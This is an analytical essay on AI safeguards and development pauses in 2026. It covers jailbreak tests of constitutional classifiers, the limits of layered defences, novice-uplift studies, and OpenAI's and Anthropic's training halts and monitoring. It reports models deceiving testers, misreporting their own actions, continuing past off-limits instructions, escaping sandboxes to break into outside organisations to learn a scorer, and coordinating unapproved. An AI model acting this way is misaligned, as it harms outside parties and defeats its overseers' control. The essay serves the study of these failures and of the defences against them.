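OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra and shelved its release. The company had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it decided against this at the end of September because the model had behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor and had sometimes misreported its own actions. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes continued without asking permission and used external tools when this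 was unsafe.

These faults came with an improvement customers would have liked, as the model was less prone to "laziness", or stopping short when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the balance between persistence and staying within bounds was hard to find, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Vetting users would not have helped much, because an honest user could have run into the same behaviour. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model.

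### What tests of the classifiers found

The most detailed public measurements of safeguards come from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes input and output classifiers based on a written list of rules, called a constitution. The rules might allow an explanation of school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training generates thousands of examples of allowed and forbidden content, other programs translate and rephrase them, and the classifiers learn from the results. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new examples.

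The researchers worried mainly about universal jailbreaks, methods that work on the great majority of dangerous questions in a field. They reasoned that a novice who wants to make a weapon needs many detailed answers and can't tell which are wrong.

Researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype model with safeguards, offering up to $15,000 for a method that would extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. No submission answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make a commercial product unusable.

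Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, trained on chemical weapons, and tested it with automated attacks, including types absent from its training. The attacks' success rate fell from 86% to less than 5%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computation. This version faced only the automated test. The 3,000 hours of attacks by people were on the earlier version, which refused 44% of traffic, so the two sets of results should not be combined.

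Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, closed part of this gap by paying people to attack systems that use less compute and have low refusal rates. A single "exchange" classifier reads the answer together with the question, since some answers look harmless alone. In a two-stage design, a classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. In the final system, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the protected model already computes while it writes, so it adds almost no compute.

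| System | Attempts by human testers | High-risk weaknesses found | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage design | 569,000 | 5 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is the clearest result. The paper's main figure, a 40-fold reduction, compares the final system with the exchange classifier, which used the most computation of the four. Compared with the earlier design, the reduction is about 29-fold, which is still enough to make a noticeable computational overhead minor. The refusal rate of 0.05% was measured over a month of real traffic, during which the system ran without blocking anything.

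The evidence that the final system is also the hardest to defeat is weaker. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk weakness, meaning an attack that answered more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. If it had been as vulnerable as the two-stage design, 198,000 attempts would have produced one or two such weaknesses. Even at the earlier design's rate, they would have produced about four, and one or none would occur by chance roughly 12% of the time.

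The testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system. Testers in the paid programme for the two-stage design also found none that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's, but experts outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Whether several hundred thousand attempts produce a universal jailbreak therefore depends on who makes them.

The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models built by others, found universal jailbreaks for every system it examined. The jailbroken systems' answers were almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. But the effort required to jailbreak a system had increased. On one system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a method that was already public. Jailbreaking another system, released six months later, required a new method and took more than 7 hours, about 40 times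 as long. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which is among the best-defended areas. Safeguards on other topics were often much easier to bypass, and basic methods still worked on some recent systems.

The institute also found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack (an R² of 0.097, where 1 is a perfect fit). It attributes the differences mostly to how much effort developers put into their defences. Its report covers models released up to October 2025, so it doesn't include Fable 5 or Astra. More recently, Anthropic claimed that testing of Fable 5 found no universal jailbreaks. Forrester repeats this claim, but it comes from the company selling the product.

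Seven hours of expert work would deter a casual user and probably many novices, but a criminal group could easily put in that time. If someone publishes the method, everyone after that needs only minutes. Much of a hosted model's protection therefore depends on how quickly the developer notices and blocks a new jailbreak.

### When layers fail together

Developers usually answer findings like these by pointing out that no layer has to be perfect. If three layers each stop 90% of harmful attempts and fail independently, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

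But suppose one method works on all three layers, so the same 10% of attempts defeat each of them. Then 100 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. Someone who tested each layer separately would measure a 90% block rate for each layer in both cases and could not tell a very good system from a poor one.

Even a small overlap in what the layers miss removes most of the benefit of combining them. Suppose that 2% of attempts use a method that defeats all three layers, and that the layers fail independently on the rest, with each still stopping 90% of attempts overall. About 2.05% of attempts then get through, around 20 times as many as with full independence. Nearly all of these use the shared method, so adding a fourth layer that also misses it would help very little.

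It is therefore better to add a layer that makes different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence that a probe, which reads the protected model's internal activations rather than text, can do this. In their comparison of scores on jailbreak attempts, a probe and a text-reading classifier agreed less than two text-reading classifiers did. Combining the probe with a text-reading classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two text-reading classifiers, although the probe had learned from the same kind of examples.

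Access limits also make existing safeguards more effective against repeated attempts to bypass them. At a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. If the developer closes the account after ten blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 1%. The attacker can open another account, but this becomes slow and expensive if each account requires a verified identity.

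An attacker may need more than one detailed answer to complete a complicated project. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a project has ten steps and the chances are independent, the attacker gets all ten answers only 0.6% of the time. But the chances may not be independent, because a universal jailbreak that works at the first step will probably work at the other nine.

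### Ten harmful requests in ten million

A developer could block almost every attack by refusing anything remotely suspicious, as the prototype with the 44% refusal rate shows. But harmful requests are very rare, so even an accurate filter can flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, 10 of them harmful, and its filter detects 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The filter will catch nine or ten harmful requests and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in a thousand will be correct.

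A filter that caught every harmful request would hardly change this, since it would catch ten rather than nine or ten. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would prevent 5,000 mistakes. A two-stage design makes this lower rate practical. On the traffic Cunningham and colleagues studied, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the more accurate classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. For 10 million exchanges, that means about 550,000 second checks and 5,000 refusals.

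Whether 10,000 false alarms are too many depends on what the developer does after each flag. If the user only has to rephrase a question, most companies would accept one false alarm per thousand requests. If the developer closed the account each time, it would ban thousands of innocent people to catch ten people misusing the model, so a ban needs much stronger evidence than a refusal. If someone spent five minutes reviewing each flag, the work would take more than 800 hours.

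Waiting for several flags before banning a user can still lead to bans on legitimate users, because false alarms don't strike at random. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in wrongful refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. A chemist who asks legitimate questions all day may therefore collect many flags and, judged by those flags alone, look like the user the developer is trying to find.

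Anthropic accepted a higher rate of interruption with Fable 5 to release it quickly. It reports that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. This rate isn't directly comparable with the rate of 0.05% of exchanges, because a session can contain many exchanges and Fable's safeguards cover cybersecurity as well as weapons. But even a rate of 1% would mean 100,000 interrupted sessions in every 10 million. Anthropic can defend that number more easily because it sends these users to an older model instead of refusing them.

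### How much help a model gives a novice

All these measurements count detailed answers. But the safeguards are meant to prevent harm, and a detailed answer may or may not bring someone closer to causing it.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work alone on tasks that model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

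Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant. Models frequently gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The researchers had switched off the safety classifiers, so the result measures how much fairly unprotected models helped novices, which is the help that such classifiers are supposed to remove.

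The trial's result does not establish that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues had expected completion rates of about 19% and 40%, and with so few successes the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, including cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They warned against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate, since newer models, better tools or more practised users could change the result.

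Models help much more with work on a computer than with work in a lab. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The difference is probably because lab work also requires steady hands and the ability to recognise a dying cell culture, which a written plan doesn't provide.

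A classifier that blocks 95% of dangerous answers in biology does not necessarily remove 95% of the danger. Even without a classifier, a mid-2025 model may have added little to the danger posed by a novice. The case for strict biology safeguards rests on more skilled users, later models, and the possibility that a single successful attack could kill a great many people.

Using a harmful answer in cybersecurity takes no laboratory work, because an exploit is text that works when someone runs it. Reducing harmful answers by the same amount, or limiting the ability itself to a small group, therefore probably prevents more harm in cybersecurity than in biology. However, the UK institute generally found that jailbreaks were easier to discover outside biology.

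### Shutting out the defenders

Cybersecurity is also where restrictions do the most damage to legitimate users. Someone who repairs a flaw may need a working exploit to check that the repair holds, but the public version of Astra refuses to write one. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits would prevent some legitimate defensive work. OpenAI also warned that the monitors might interrupt long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

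One argument for the limits is that, like strong security, they give defenders time to repair software before attackers get a comparable tool. The UK institute calls this period an "adaptation buffer". It may last only a few months, and its value depends on how much defenders get done before it ends.

Infrastructure providers are a sensible first group of trusted users because a repair to widely used software protects everyone who runs it, including people who never had access to the model. A hospital with its own outdated systems benefits less. It has to wait for a wider programme, and meanwhile it faces attackers who may be using a different model. Vetting more organisations would help the hospital, but each new account is one more that somebody could steal or misuse.

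### Persuasion and autonomy

Vetting users works best for weapons knowledge. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask for detailed help with a dangerous pathogen, and most of them work for institutions that can confirm who they are. The developer can refuse this help to everyone else without making the product much worse.

Persuasion is different because almost everyone has a legitimate use for it. A charity, a political party and a foreign disinformation campaign might all ask for a moving letter to undecided voters, and the harm may depend only on who sends it and how many copies they send. No classifier can detect that from the text of the letter. Restricting the best models may also fail to keep the ability scarce, because the UK institute found that small open-weight models trained specifically for persuasion could rival larger and more expensive ones.

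Checking users' identities does not address risks that come from a model's own autonomy. The UK institute tested Astra before release in simulated cybersecurity exercises, without OpenAI's standard safeguards. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack (one that reaches victims through software they depend on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests, Astra continued even after being told that the targets were off limits. The institute cautioned that the model may have recognised the exercise as a simulation.

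OpenAI had reported the opposite ranking from its own test, modelled on the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. The tests used different situations, so both results may be correct, but the disagreement makes it hard to say how likely Astra is to exceed its instructions in general. A trusted security tester might face more of this risk than an ordinary customer, because the tester's version has fewer limits on cyber abilities.

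Safeguards can still reduce the risks from a model's autonomy when vetting users can't. The monitors that stop Astra's unauthorised actions work the same way whoever the user is, but they have to act quickly because an agent can do damage before anyone reviews a log.

### Use inside the company

A developer's own staff and automated systems can still use a model that is withheld from customers. GPT-6.1 Astra had no public users after OpenAI shelved it, but the company still planned to work on it. A model that misbehaves during such work could affect outside parties through the developer's network connections, as happened to Hugging Face.

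OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards for testing when that incident occurred. Based on later tests, the company believes the safeguards would have prevented it. If so, safeguards built for customers would also have been useful inside the company. But testing pre-mitigation risk requires switching them off, so the version of a model in the laboratory is often the most dangerous one.

Developers can solve part of this by monitoring internal use as closely as customer use. OpenAI describes its monitoring of Astra's customers as similar to its existing internal monitoring. Such monitoring covers the period after a model exists, but it does not settle whether the company should continue training a model whose behaviour it cannot yet contain.

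## Development restriction: stopping or conditioning further training

A model can cause harm while its developer is still training it, testing it or using it in-house. Limits on customers don't prevent this harm, and good security does little, because the running model can attack someone else's computers while its weights stay where they are. To prevent this harm, the developer has to restrict its own work, by stopping it or changing the conditions under which it continues.

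### How a model can do harm before release

A model's opportunity to cause harm depends on the kind of training. In pretraining, the first stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text and takes no actions. In reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training process adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. To practise fixing a program or looking up information, the model needs tools for running code, opening files or visiting websites. Tests of dangerous abilities use similar setups.

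OpenAI was running a test of this kind when its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the models lacked the usual safeguards because OpenAI expected the sandbox to contain them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main aim was to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

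KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several similar incidents at other developers. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and announced in July that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta disclosed an intrusion by its Muse model in August. In September, Google disclosed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, but only after a newspaper asked about it.

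All of these break-ins happened during tests, so a rule against further training would not have prevented them. A restriction on development therefore also has to cover testing and the work staff do with a model before its release.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave some staff access to a model trained for long, open-ended tasks, then paused access because the model failed in ways earlier tests had missed. The company used those failures to build new tests. The model was valuable to OpenAI. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the model's mathematical work had led to the disproof of a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős. But the persistence that let it keep working on a problem also gave it more chances to do something its users had not asked for.

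### From a full halt to conditions

In a full halt, the developer stops all work that would make a model more capable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (Beta) required this for any model still rated Critical risk after mitigation, with an exception for safety work.

A developer can also stop only one kind of training. Stopping RL temporarily takes away the model's tools, and with them many of its chances to act. Postponing pretraining delays a more capable model but doesn't affect existing ones. OpenAI stopped some of its RL in August 2026, and Anthropic postponed pretraining in November.

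The mildest restriction lets training continue under set conditions, such as isolation from the internet or constant monitoring. The Insider describes Control Room, the system OpenAI uses to enforce its conditions. Every research job has its own identifier, and the software that runs the model needs permission from Control Room before it returns any output. Once someone decides to stop a job, its output ends within 35 seconds. A job in which the model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety justification. If Control Room breaks down, all requests fail until it works again, so an attacker cannot get output by disabling it.

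Conditions on training can stay in force for years, whereas a company under commercial pressure will want to end a halt as soon as it can. But training under conditions still produces a more capable model, and the developer then has to guard its weights and decide who may use it.

### The objection to stopping at Critical

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, welcomed the Beta in *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* and liked that OpenAI had separate thresholds for release and for further training. But he objected that a company that trains a model until it becomes Critical and then stops has still made a Critical model, which he called "a dangerous thing to have around at all". He proposed forbidding any training that could plausibly take a model across the threshold, and returning to an earlier version if a model crossed it anyway.

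Mowshowitz's objection is clearest for a model that can copy itself out of OpenAI's systems, because by the time testers discover this ability, the model may already have used it. A model with Critical persuasion would be a danger to the testers themselves, and he suggested deleting its weights.

He also objected to relying on mitigations that the company would apply later. Some of these may not exist during training. For example, a developer might add refusals near the end, because a model that refuses to hack cannot train on hacking tasks. The Beta's rule depended on the post-mitigation score, which may therefore describe a safer version of the model than the one being trained.

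OpenAI's Beta framework also allowed a forecast to trigger a halt, which partly answers Mowshowitz's objection. If such forecasts were reliable, this would come close to the rule he wanted.

The reliability of development restrictions depends partly on how often the developer tests. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for planning to test at every doubling of effective compute, compared with every fourfold increase at Anthropic. Even with a doubling, the model receives as much training between two tests as it had received in total before the first, and with a fourfold increase it receives three times as much. A sudden jump in ability between tests could take the model past the threshold.

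The exemption for safety work is harder to judge. Without it, a halt would prevent anyone from training a dangerous model to behave better. But safety work involves running the model, and training it to follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful for an attack. Someone also has to decide which work qualifies, and under the Beta, OpenAI made that decision.

Events in 2026 mostly support Mowshowitz. OpenAI already had Astra when it rated the model Critical on 1 September, and no forecast had led the company to stop before reaching that threshold.

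Even Mowshowitz's rule might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened about seven weeks before OpenAI rated any model Critical. To prevent it, OpenAI would have needed a lower threshold or a better idea of what its models could do. Mowshowitz had also asked for lower thresholds and wanted development to halt at High for autonomy.

### What version 2 requires

In version 2, OpenAI requires extra safeguards during development for models that "have reached or are forecasted to reach" Critical, whether or not it plans to release them. This answers part of the objection, because these safeguards must cover the model during training.

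The instruction to halt is less clear, because it lapses once OpenAI has "specified" protections that meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this would let OpenAI resume development as soon as it had written them down. But OpenAI elsewhere requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, so the protections probably must also work before development resumes.

OpenAI had not published such a standard when Astra approached the threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that by 18 August, some Astra training and testing met the stricter requirements the company had since introduced and could go ahead, while many other jobs were still waiting. The company moved safety and alignment jobs to the new environments first.

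The Critical rating therefore led to training under conditions rather than a full halt. OpenAI can argue that this complied with version 2, since it had specified safeguards and was applying them. But it wrote the standard after it needed one and then judged its own compliance. Outsiders had no earlier text they could use to check whether the new requirements were strict enough.

### The threshold for self-improvement

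The Critical threshold for AI self-improvement raises a similar timing problem. OpenAI would consider a model Critical if it were a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it caused a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. That faster pace must last for "several months".

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a 2026 critique, argues that both signs come too late. If "several months" means six, OpenAI would make the equivalent of 30 months of progress at the 2024 pace (5 × 6) before it had to halt. The critique rounds this up to about three years. It notes that Anthropic had used a doubling of the pace as its threshold. Six months at double the pace would equal only 12 months of progress.

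The critique also complains that nobody could tell when OpenAI had reached the threshold. OpenAI does not define a generational improvement or describe a test for a superhuman researcher. Even the best-measured trend, in pretraining efficiency, has an uncertainty range of 4.5 to 14.3 months, and the critique suggests that uncertainty this large could hide a fivefold acceleration. This may go too far, since a fivefold change is larger than that roughly threefold range. But a few months of data would give a rougher estimate than a long series, so people arguing about a halt could easily disagree about whether the acceleration was real.

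OpenAI would also be judging itself. For its GPT-5.5 model, outside organisations tested biological and cyber abilities, but none tested self-improvement.

The critique proposes replacing the threshold with a simpler one. Development would halt when a model could succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months, and an independent body would decide when this had happened. The critique acknowledges that two months is somewhat arbitrary. The larger difficulty is that testers would need many two-month tasks and would have to measure how long people take to do them. The critique estimates that there are roughly two years left to prepare, so this work would have to start soon.

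### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if safeguards were not ready. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's new policy keeps part of the commitment for when the company is ahead. A reader quotes an appendix to the policy in a comment on *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a piece of fiction on the forum LessWrong. If Anthropic has a lead, it must "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it has used up the lead. With a two-month lead, it would have to delay for at most two months, even if the safety work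 took longer.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has defended this reasoning in two later essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that not building AI would either deprive people of its benefits or place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. On this view, a careful company that stops alone mostly lets less careful ones get ahead.

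Critics doubt that Anthropic needs to stay in front. The company describes its strategy as a "race to the top", in which it shows that responsible practices are possible and its competitors copy them. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's pursuit of more capable models also encourages others to race. He adds that, as Amodei admits, a company can set an example from second place. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it called for the race to slow down.

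Both critics' arguments apply to the February revision, though neither was writing about it. If two companies are level, a policy like Anthropic's would not oblige either of them to stop, because neither has a lead. Amodei says that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the promise may seldom apply. Companies are also most tempted to cut corners when the race is closest, which is when the promise constrains them least.

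The old pledge may have been worth less than it seemed, though, because a company might well break a promise to pause for as long as necessary regardless of what competitors do. If Anthropic would not have kept the pledge, the public is better off knowing that.

### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic delayed training later that year anyway, and OpenAI stopped work several times. The table lists the main stoppages.

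| Start | Developer | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Staff access to the model for long tasks | Limited access back by 22 July |
| July | OpenAI | Use of frontier models on research computers where they could run code or reach the internet | Lifted job by job |
| Summer | OpenAI | RL on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Summer | OpenAI | The largest planned RL run | Until 28 August |
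| Summer | Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks |

The two-week pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped part of its development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them as an intruder would, and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and trained smaller models first to see how they behaved. Business Today reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, told reporters that staff could not proceed until their work met the new requirements, however long that took.

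Anthropic's stoppage in the summer received less attention. The company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations.

In September, a model in training at OpenAI reached the internet from an environment that was meant to be offline, and contacted an outside chatbot. New monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, and resumed them on 1 October.

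OpenAI had also replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through the new monitors. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than the September alert, because OpenAI knew about the July incident when it extended the monitoring. Still, that margin leaves plenty of time to stop a job. A faster attack might leave none, and the delay would come mainly from detection and review, since stopping a job takes 35 seconds.

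Unlike the others, Anthropic's delay in November was not prompted by an incident. The company put off pretraining its next model until January and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by then. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of technical staff moved to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others would follow, including leaders of capabilities work. Anthropic also began setting up computing systems that better protect model weights, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

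Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it may use a new frontier model to help create later ones. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, with an exception for safety work. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors. These measures are all voluntary, and Amodei presents them as experiments that the company may change.

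### Training without the internet

When OpenAI restarted training in October, it cut its frontier models off from the live internet. They can still use browsers and write code, but they work in an "offline world" of stored web pages (Engadget, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). For example, a model can practise searching for a train ticket without accessing a real booking site.

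OpenAI already had reason to doubt that environments designed to be isolated actually were. After the Hugging Face incident, it kept a few connections for services such as logging and authentication, then had teams of AI agents attack its own systems. The agents found weaknesses in almost every one of these services, which OpenAI repaired. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI also reported that the agents had found no easy route to the internet that would have let them hide from its monitors.

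The repairs probably did not remove every weakness. In late October, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. A more capable model may also find flaws that today's models miss, so OpenAI needs to keep testing its isolation as its models improve.

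Isolating a model from the internet during training is inconvenient and can also make safety problems harder to detect. A model trained only on stored pages first encounters real websites after training, so some kinds of misbehaviour may not appear until then. The developer therefore needs another stage of careful testing before release. OpenAI has said that it will restore internet access when its safeguards improve enough, but it has not explained what improvements that would require.

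### What eleven days buy

A pause gives safety work time to catch up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) estimated that the length of task an AI model can complete doubles roughly every four months, or 122 days. At that rate, a pause of *d* days postpones growth of roughly 2^(*d*/122) − 1, which is about 6% for 11 days. If OpenAI would otherwise have had a model that could complete ten-hour tasks on 1 October, the 11-day pause would have left it with one that could complete tasks of about 9.4 hours.

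| Length of pause | Share of a doubling | Growth postponed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days (OpenAI, September) | 9% | 6% |
| 14 days (OpenAI, summer) | 11% | 8% |
| 42 days (Anthropic, from November) | 34% | 27% |
| 90 days (Amodei's longest proposed wait) | 74% | 67% |

The figures for the first two pauses are probably too high, because the calculation assumes that all progress stops, but researchers can design the next run while the current one is paused. The figure for 90 days is even less certain, because Amodei's proposal would only stop the use of a new model for research, and staff could keep using older ones.

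The pace of progress also affects what a pause can achieve. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in the autumn and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. At that rate, Anthropic would have to stop for half of every year to return to the earlier pace through pauses alone.

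Conditions can slow development more than a short halt does. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. With a fixed amount of computing power, the company can do only 1/1.2, or 83%, as much of this work. Over a year, it would lose about 61 days of work, more than five times the September pause. The real slowdown is smaller if factors other than computing power limit the research, but the overhead lasts as long as the monitoring does.

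The main benefit of OpenAI's pause in September, however, was that it kept models from running in an environment with specific weaknesses. OpenAI could repair many of them in 11 days, and models left running during that time might have found them first. The benefit would have been just as large if AI progress had been slow, so the growth a pause postpones is not the best measure of its value.

Alignment is different because nobody has a list of repairs that would complete the work. If a developer needed another year of research to make a model reliably follow its instructions, 11 days would provide 3% of that time and six weeks about 12%. Six weeks could achieve more if the company moved many people to the problem, as Anthropic says it has done. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes Dan Shipper, who runs the software and media company Every, as saying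 that researchers inside the labs had found the problem "more long-term and widespread" than they first thought. If so, a developer probably can't fix the model itself during a pause of a few weeks, though it can fix the environment around the model.

### What rivals do meanwhile

A pause by one company delays the world's most capable model by no more than that company's lead over its competitors. If the leader is six weeks ahead and stops for three months, a competitor catches up halfway through. A pause by a company that is not leading does not delay the most capable model.

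Amodei called Anthropic's six weeks "substantial" because they would use up half the lead of a company three months ahead of its closest US rival. He also estimates that US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The best open-weight models may be even closer, so a long pause could also end with a comparable model that anyone can download.

But a developer can prevent its own accidents whatever its rivals do. OpenAI's test caused the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI could have prevented it by stopping the test or containing the models properly, regardless of Chinese developers' progress. The argument about rivals is stronger for dangers that arise once any model has a certain ability, such as helping with a biological weapon, than for damage that a company's own experiments do to outsiders.

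Pausing still puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, and this is the main argument for coordination. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI acknowledged this effect from its September pause. OpenAI's proposal for shared capability thresholds is partly meant to keep more careful companies from falling behind. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called in August for tools to coordinate the pace "across labs and across countries".

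Amodei proposes a law that would let regulators block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. An expert agency would set the thresholds, and he does not suggest any values. He argues that voluntary measures are not enough because a single company that refuses to comply could endanger the public. His proposal partly matches Karpf's position, although the companies would presumably still have a large influence on the thresholds.

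Coordination also requires a way to check that others have stopped. Training runs take place on private computers, so a competitor cannot easily tell whether a data centre is training a frontier model or serving customers. Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside every frontier company, with access similar to an employee's. They could confirm that a run had stopped and see whether the company was using the time for repairs. Evaluators in US companies could not do the same for a developer in China, which is why Amodei also wants the two governments to coordinate on safety. Until they do, a US developer that pauses has to decide how much of its lead over Chinese developers it is willing to give up.

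## How developers decide that a mitigation is enough

A restriction usually ends when someone at the company decides that a protection is good enough, since no lock, classifier or monitor removes all risk. In the Beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI relied on a test score to make this decision. In version 2, it asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Since September 2026, it has been working towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a specified activity is acceptably safe.

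### A score, a finding and an argument

The hypothetical biology model would face a different check under each approach. Under the Beta, it could be released because it scores Medium with safeguards on. Anyone who had the scores could tell whether OpenAI had followed its rule. But a score reflects only what the tests measure, and training can lower the score without removing the danger.

Under version 2, staff can present evidence that no single test would capture. Suppose an expert needs seven hours to get past the biology model's classifiers, and the company closes most abusive accounts within a day. Someone then has to decide whether these safeguards are enough, but the framework contains no figure to compare them with. Two careful people could apply the same rule to the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

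A safety case should show the steps between the evidence and the conclusion. Its main claim might be that releasing the biology model will not help a novice make a weapon. Narrower claims would support it, such as that the classifiers stop nearly all dangerous answers, that the company blocks new jailbreaks before many people can use them, and that thieves cannot get the weights. A critic can then challenge each claim separately and see, for example, whether the claim about jailbreaks rests on one short exercise.

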